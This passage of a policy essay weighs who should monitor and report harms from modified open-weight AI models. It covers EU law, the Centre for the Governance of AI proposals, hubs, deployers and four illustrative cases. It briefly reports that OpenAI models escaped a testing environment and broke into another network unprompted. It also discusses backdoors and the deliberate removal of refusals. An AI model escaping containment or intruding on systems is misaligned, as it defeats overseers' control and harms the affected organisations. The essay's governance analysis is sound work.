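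The Act has lighter rules for "open-source software stewards", organisations such as non-profit foundations that provide sustained support for free software intended for commercial use but are not its manufacturer. They must have a cybersecurity policy and cooperate with the authorities, but are exempt from the Act's fines. Their reporting duties begin on 11 December 2027. According to ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026), stewards must report only to the extent that they take part in developing the product. A foundation that pays for meetings and legal advice would therefore have less to report than one whose staff write the code.

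From the same date, a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must tell whoever makes or maintains it, even if the component is free. It must also address the vulnerability in its own product. If it writes a fix, it must share the relevant code or documentation with the maintainer. The EU's AI Act does not give ordinary modifiers a similar duty to warn the original developer.

The duty works only if manufacturers know where their components came from. EU food law requires each business to be able to identify who supplied an ingredient and which businesses it supplied in turn, so that regulators can trace contamination in both directions. Williams and colleagues describe this rule as "one step back – one step forward" and suggest that modifiers could keep records of the original model and their changes to it. An open-weight developer could not keep matching records of everyone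 who downloaded its model unless it required them to identify themselves.

Whether the Cyber Resilience Act covers a modified AI model depends on how people use it. Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act’s Reporting Started Last Friday, September 11* (2026) explains that the Act covers software that runs on a user's own machine, even if it is free, when a company supplies it commercially. The Act does not necessarily cover software that people only reach remotely, such as a website, but an app that depends on the manufacturer's servers can bring those servers within its scope. Anyone who substantially modifies a covered product and puts it on the market takes on the manufacturer's duties for the affected part, or for the whole product if the change affects the security of the whole product.

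If the Act covered a Case B product, a firm that found a backdoor in its base model might have to warn the original developer. However, the Act defines software as computer code, which may not include a file of weights. A hobbyist's upload in Case C would normally fall outside the Act because it isn't commercial, and hosting files on an open repository doesn't by itself make a hub responsible for them. The comparison also doesn't hold for harms that aren't security flaws, such as dangerous medical advice. Nor does it hold for repairs, because a maintainer can correct faulty code and publish it, while removing a fault from a model may require retraining the original and every derivative.

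## Who should monitor and report on derivative models?

Regulators of aircraft, medical devices and chemicals can usually find the company that changed a product, because it needs their approval or registration to sell the result. Most people who modify AI models don't need approval or registration. Researchers and companies disagree about whether original developers, modifiers, hosts and hubs, deployers or a public body should monitor the modified models. Some would create no new duty and rely on voluntary guidance and tort law, which lets injured people sue those responsible.

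### Three options from the Centre for the Governance of AI

The most detailed proposal is a March 2025 paper by Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation in Oxford. They assumed that governments would regulate the developers of powerful original models, and compared three options for dealing with the people who modify those models. A government could combine the options.

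A government could regulate modifiers directly by requiring them to register, update the original model's documentation, test their versions, replace safeguards they have weakened, report incidents and adopt internal safety policies. The regulator could then act against a dangerous modification without waiting for the original developer. Even a light duty such as registration would show regulators who modifies models and how. But the rules would apply to thousands of people and firms instead of a few large companies. Small firms would find compliance relatively expensive, and some might ignore the rules, expecting a stretched regulator to miss them.

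A government could instead make original developers responsible for reducing the risks of modification. They might have to test likely changes, monitor what customers do with their fine-tuning services, check customers' identities and leave a safety margin. In one of the paper's examples, a developer would have to block fine-tuning that used more than 10 per cent of the compute used to train the original model, or run extra checks before allowing it. Large developers of closed models already do some of this, and the regulator would deal with fewer companies.

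Williams and colleagues acknowledged that many of these measures are impractical for open models. The rules would also leave a loophole if they restricted only the original developer, because a company barred from training on certain data could set up a subsidiary to fine-tune the finished model on that data. Developers held responsible for other people's changes might ban modification or keep users' conversations for long periods to prove they were complying.

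The remaining option is to add no regulation. Governments could clarify how tort law applies to modifiers and publish voluntary guidance. Tort law can deal with harms that no legislator foresaw, and it penalises only harm that has happened. But an injured person would have to prove that a developer or modifier was careless and that this caused the injury, which is difficult when the companies hold most of the information. Guidance is quicker to introduce than a law and lets a government test requirements before making them compulsory. It can also influence what courts regard as reasonable care. But many small modifiers would probably never follow it.

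Williams and colleagues recommended that governments introduce these measures in stages, starting with guidance. The guidance would advise modifiers to choose models whose developers provide documentation and accept incident reports, and to report incidents promptly. It would advise original developers to recommend tests, number their versions clearly and warn modifiers whose changes look dangerous. When governments regulate original developers, they should require risk assessments to consider likely modifications. If modified models still cause enough harm, governments should add duties for a small group of modifiers.

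Waiting for evidence of harm works only if someone is collecting it. Williams and colleagues found verifiable examples of harm by modifiers "surprisingly scarce". They suggested that it is hard to prove that a modification caused a particular harm, and that journalists tend to report the misuse of a system without asking whether anyone had modified the model. Weak monitoring would therefore produce little evidence for a monitoring duty, even if one were needed.

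### Which modifiers should have duties?

A good rule for deciding which modifiers to cover would track risk, be easy to measure and hard to game, and avoid including too many people. Williams and colleagues listed more than a dozen possible criteria and found drawbacks in all of them. A firm's revenue is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. A compute threshold would miss people who remove a model's refusals, because that takes little compute. A rule about training data on biological weapons would track risk more closely, but regulators might be unable to separate such data from ordinary biology data. Gains in a model's abilities are probably a good guide, but nobody can measure them until the modified model exists.

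They therefore suggested a combination. A modifier would have duties only if the original model was already subject to regulation and at least one of these conditions applied:

- The modifier intentionally or knowingly altered the model's safeguards in a significant way.
- The modifier had other reasons to believe that the change could have created an unacceptable risk. For example, the original developer had warned against it, the new model was much better at tasks in a dangerous field, or the change had used a great deal of compute.

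A modifier that met the test would have to register with the authorities, describing the original model, the changes and its plans for the new version. It would also have to show either that the changes did not raise the risk to an unacceptable level or that it had dealt with the added risk, for instance by adding safeguards or confining the model to a restricted environment. It could rely on the original developer's "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It would not need to start again if its changes did not materially affect that argument. Aviation has a similar rule, which lets a company rely on the original certificate for the parts of an aircraft that its change does not affect.

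Williams and colleagues proposed setting the compute condition very high at first, for example at a tenth of the compute that makes an original model subject to regulation. If that were the EU's threshold for systemic risk, 10^25 FLOP, the figure for modifiers would be 10^24. Suppose that the original took 5×10^25 FLOP to train:

| Modification | EU one-third rule | Williams and colleagues' test |
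|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with 10^22 FLOP, safeguards intact | No duties | Probably no duties |
| Deliberate removal of refusals with very little compute | No duties | Duties |
| Further training with 10^25 FLOP | No duties | Probably duties |

The test matches danger better than the EU's rule, but it does little about accidents. UltraMedical would fall outside it because the original Llama model took far less than 10^25 FLOP to train. Even with a larger original, a firm could weaken a model's refusals unknowingly, and if it never checked the result, it might have no reason to suspect a problem. A firm that checked and found the fault would then have more duties than one that didn't check.

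Williams and colleagues accepted that their broader condition relies on modifiers' own judgement, but considered this necessary because modifications vary so much. Regulators could reduce this reliance by specifying when a modifier ought to suspect a risk. But if an original developer warned that any fine-tuning can weaken refusals, as Qi and colleagues' experiments showed, nearly every modifier would have a reason to suspect one. Requiring every firm that sells a derivative to run one cheap, standard refusal test would be simpler, although it would cover more firms than Williams and colleagues wanted.

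Registration could also face a constitutional challenge in the United States. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system for them should include free-speech protections anyway. Anonymous uploaders might therefore have a legal argument against registering, in addition to a practical way to avoid it.

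### How much can original developers do before release?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed in July 2026 that all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, undergo compulsory tests before release. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons and alignment, meaning whether a model reliably behaves as people intend. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. Amodei argued that open-weight models may carry higher risks than closed ones because developers have little control over them after release.

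The best argument for putting the duty on the original developer is that one set of tests can inform everyone who builds on the model. Reflection AI, an American developer of open-weight models, tested its model Beam for risks involving weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, with help from outside evaluators. It rated the added risk "limited" in all four categories it assessed. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rachel Appleton Brings Experience in AI Transparency to an Open-Model Developer* (2026), Reflection acknowledges that users can remove a model's safeguards after release. Its safety framework therefore allows it to withhold a model whose severe risks it could not reverse. It also gave only vetted organisations early access to Laser, a tool that tests cybersecurity defences.

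However, tests before release can't find faults that modifiers introduce later. Williams and colleagues would have the developer consider likely modifications and leave a margin for them. This works fairly well for abilities that derivatives inherit, but it would not have revealed that one medical derivative of a Llama model was much less safe than another. Someone else would still have to look for such faults after release.

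In *Responsibility follows control*, written in July 2026, Dries Buytaert, founder of the open-source web publishing project Drupal, would let a government block a model's release only in exceptional cases. The release would have to make mass-casualty or comparable harm much easier than existing tools do, and blocking it would have to reduce the danger meaningfully instead of moving the model to another country or website. He had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model had reached that level, but thought one eventually would.

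### Should responsibility follow control?

Buytaert mainly proposes dividing duties according to what each party controls. Original developers would be responsible for testing and the decision to release. Hubs and other distributors would be responsible for information about a model's origin and the integrity of its files, product builders for permissions and deployment, and users for deliberate misuse. He compares this with road safety, where governments set standards for cars, require drivers to pass tests, and license bars.

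Deployers matter in this scheme because they decide what a model can do. A model may write a command that deletes a database, but the command runs only if the surrounding software and the database permit it. A deployer can also require human approval, keep logs and make actions reversible. The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade association for business software companies, takes a similar position in *Supporting Choice in the AI Model Ecosystem* (2026), asking governments to "tie responsibility to conduct, not release" and to publish guidance on checking where open models came from and whether their files are intact.

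The Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* divides the work in more detail. It draws on an April 2024 workshop that the organisation held with the code-sharing site GitHub. Participants discussed whether model providers, modifiers, hosting services or application developers should take each of 15 measures to prevent, detect or respond to harm. To limit sexual images made without a person's consent, for example, providers could screen their training data, and both providers and modifiers could add filters. Hosting services could restrict models tailored to produce the images, application developers could let users report them, and social media companies could limit their spread.

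The workshop reached only partial agreement on the tasks that matter most after release. Participants marked two of the four roles as needing further exploration for monitoring misuse and user feedback, and one role for setting up incident-reporting channels. The Partnership on AI also distinguished reckless use from deliberate misuse. Better instructions help a careless firm but do not stop someone who removes safeguards on purpose, so governments also need protections outside AI, such as biosecurity rules.

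The main weakness of Buytaert's principle is that an organisation can give up control deliberately. A developer loses control of derivatives by publishing the weights, and a host can choose not to read requests. If duties always shrank with control, both would have a reason to keep as little control as possible. Buytaert answers that the developer is responsible for the decision to release. That covers the developer, but a law would still have to specify how much a host must look at.

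A duty to monitor and report could sensibly fall on hosts and hubs, because there are far fewer of them than modifiers. A hub is also the only company that can clearly see an anonymous upload. According to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang’s five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia’s next steps*, versions of the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro without safeguards are available on Hugging Face, which the article describes as an Nvidia property. If so, Nvidia would have commercial reasons both to protect the hub's reputation and to keep the rules for hubs light.

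The best reason not to make hubs remove all such files, also given in the article, is that security researchers can use them to find vulnerabilities without depending on a closed model. People who intended harm could also move to another site. But without removing files, a hub could still test the most popular uploads, check their declared parent models, pass complaints to the original developer and notify people who had built on a faulty file. Hosts could have a duty to look for clear signs of serious misuse, as long as it applied to all of them.

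Deployers are easier to find than anonymous uploaders, and they learn quickly when a product fails. But each sees only its own users, so a duty on deployers alone would miss rare harms unless they shared their reports. Criminal deployers will not report. Deployers also need information from further up the supply chain. A hospital can control what a medical model does with patient records, but it can't repair a backdoor or tell other hospitals which models share the fault.

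### The 2024 plan for government monitoring

A public body could collect evidence from everyone else and publish what it learned. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, recommended something close to this, while advising against restricting open-weight models at that time. According to the AI Alliance, an industry and research group that supports open AI, the agency wanted the government to "actively monitor and maintain the capacity to quickly respond" to specific risks. Officials would collect and evaluate evidence, then act on the results.

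Since then the United States has largely followed the advice not to restrict open weights, but apart from testing some Chinese models, it has not built a monitoring system to accompany that policy. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order that had led to the report, and the voluntary tests he introduced in June 2026 reportedly exempt open weights.

Events in the summer of 2026 increased the pressure to act. During an internal test, OpenAI models escaped their testing environment and broke into another organisation's network without being told to. AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026) reports that members of Congress responded with a bill to require a "kill switch" for AI models, a requirement that developers could not meet for copies other people had downloaded. The administration was also considering sanctions on Chinese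 developers over alleged theft of American technology. Senators complained in the Office of Senator Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) that the administration's "ad hoc and unpredictable" approach gave customers more reason to choose Chinese open-weight models.

Congress has since considered a bill that would encourage the adoption of American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Such warnings could be useful, but a government that looked mainly for faults in foreign models would miss backdoors and weak refusals in derivatives of American ones. A monitoring body would need to choose models by how many people use them and how much harm they could do. It is unclear who in Congress would oversee such a body. Lau and colleagues report that Hakeem Jeffries, who is due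 to become speaker in January, had not ruled out a special panel on AI, but that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one.

Fees could pay for a public monitoring body, as they do for much of the EU's drug monitoring. A charge on hosts, like the one New York will soon impose on large developers, could fund tests of widely used model families. The body would see few private requests itself, so it would work better alongside compulsory reports from hosts and sellers than in place of them.

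### The case against new duties

On 24 July 2026, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and other companies published a letter defending open weights, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). It had 77 signatories three days later, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* (2026), and more than 270 by the time Microsoft closed the list. The letter concedes that "modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse". It asks for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" and warns against premature restrictions. Its policy requests include shared tools for evaluating models but no duty to monitor derivatives.

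The signatories had commercial interests in the outcome. Nvidia sells the chips that run the models, Hugging Face distributes them, and Together AI, Fireworks AI and Groq, three of the five hosts whose filters RUSI reviewed, sell access to the models. But OpenAI and Google, which earn money from closed models, also signed. Dille (2026) reported in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* that in December the BSA again urged lawmakers to preserve this access, stressing lower costs across many industries.

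American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones when companies buy access through a provider, according to congressional findings summarised in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026). A fixed compliance cost would weigh most heavily on small firms. If registering a derivative and proving its safety cost $200,000, it would take 20 per cent of the revenue of a firm that earned $1 million a year, and 0.02 per cent for a firm that earned $1 billion. A duty to declare the parent model, run a standard test and pass on serious complaints would cost much less. Williams and colleagues' requirement that the original model already be regulated would also spare most small models.

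**Entrenchment.** More than 200 startups told the administration in July that restricting foreign models could weaken startups and create a monopoly among the AI giants, according to The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute Europe, which studies corporate concentration, says he believes many people at the large American labs are sincere about safety, but notes that cheaper models threaten those labs commercially. The article also cites Mozilla's estimate that the best open-weight models were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones.

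This is a good reason to distrust rules that only the largest companies can afford, and to let an independent body set the tests. It is a weaker argument against incident reports, which would cost a firm little unless its product caused serious harm. Light duties on hosts and hubs could help small modifiers, who would learn of faults in the original model that they could not have found themselves.

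**Privacy.** Companies value open weights partly because they can keep their data on their own machines, and compulsory monitoring could take that away. Williams and colleagues had the same worry about original developers storing conversations to show they comply. This objection rules out monitoring private computers, but it is much weaker against testing public files or reporting a fault without including anyone's conversation.

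**Models published abroad.** American or European rules may not reach a developer in China, and strict rules at home could push customers towards foreign models. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that penalising open weights in the United States would favour closed systems there and leave leadership in open models to other countries. Amodei accepts that compulsory testing would work only if it were global and included China. He thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons may be possible because China would also benefit.

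Duties further down the chain depend less on such an agreement. A country can require hosts that serve its residents, and companies that sell products there, to report serious incidents wherever the model comes from. Khawam (2026) similarly argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. These chokepoints don't cover a file already downloaded to a private computer.

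The letter also argues that openness improves safety because more people can examine the models and more defenders can use them. Amodei agreed with much of the letter but not with this as a general rule. He gave the example of a model helping someone make a dangerous virus quickly when a defence would take years to develop. Open models helped Hugging Face investigate a break-in, but that is little evidence of how they would affect safety in biology. The argument is also about whether to publish weights, and a government can allow publication and still require someone to report any harm that follows.

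Relying on tort law and guidance would avoid most of these drawbacks, but it would produce few warnings before someone was hurt, and companies would still have a reason to avoid learning about harms. Supporters of this approach can reply that a legal duty also achieves little when nobody can enforce it, as is the case with most rules aimed at anonymous uploaders.

### Seven tasks in four cases

Monitoring involves several tasks, and different organisations are suited to different ones. Someone has to test a model before release, trace which original it came from, detect harm, report it, warn others who use related models, correct the fault and compensate the people it injured. In the table, a capital letter means a position would give the task to someone who could do it well in that case. A small letter means only part of the work would get done, and a missing letter means nobody would do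 it. Each row assumes that a government adopts that position alone and that the companies it can identify obey the law. The entries are judgements based on what each organisation can see and control.

| Who has the duty | Test | Trace | Detect | Report | Warn others | Correct | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original developer | A b c d | A b c | A b c | A b c | A b c d | A | A b c |
| Modifier | A B d | A B c d | A B d | A B d | A b d | A B d | A B d |
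| Hosts and hubs | A b c | A b c | A B c | A B c | A b c | A b c | A b |
| Deployer | a b c d | a b c d | a b c d | a b c d | a b | a b c d | A B c d |
| Public body funded by fees | a b c d | a b c | a b c | a b c | A b c d | none | A B c d |
| Tort law and guidance only | a b | a b | a b | a b | a | a b | A B d |

Case A, fine-tuning through a closed developer's service, is the easiest. The developer can test the new version, monitor its use, and repair or withdraw it, so a duty on the developer would cover every task. The main question is how the developer and its customer should divide the cost of injuries, and they can largely settle this by contract.

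In Case B, where a firm sells a product built on open weights, a duty on the modifier covers most of what is needed because the firm runs the product and earns money from it. The duty works less well for warning others, because the firm can tell the original developer about a fault but neither has a list of everyone else who built on the same model. A hub could warn the modifiers that declared their base model, and a public body could publish the warning for the rest.

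No position fully handles Case C, in which an anonymous user uploads a medical model with weakened refusals, a clinic builds it into an internal assistant, and the assistant recommends a fatal combination of drugs. A duty on modifiers fails because nobody can find the uploader. The original developer may have tested its own model thoroughly and had no reason to know that the derivative existed. The hub could have tested the file, but with thousands of uploads a day it would have had to choose which ones to test. The clinic is the most likely to notice the death, and a duty on deployers would make it report the death and probably pay damages. But the clinic could not warn others that had downloaded the file, and the hub could remove the file only from its own site.

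If the clinic, the hub and the original developer all had duties, the clinic's report could lead the hub to label the file and notify the accounts that had downloaded it. That would be a large improvement on the present, but it depends on a lawful organisation noticing the harm. If the downloader were a fraudster, nobody in the chain would have a reason to report. A victim could still complain to the police or a public body, but might not know which model had written the fraudulent messages, so the complaint might never reach anyone who could connect it to the upload.

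Case D, private use, includes both businesses and criminal groups. An employer that adapts a model to rank job applicants is both a modifier and a deployer, and it can do most of the tasks if the law requires them. Regulators would rely on its honesty, complaints from applicants and occasional inspections. A criminal group would ignore every duty in the table. Testing before release is the only task that could limit what such a group can do, and only if a bad result led the developer to change the model or keep its weights private. It is too late for testing to have this effect on models that are already public.
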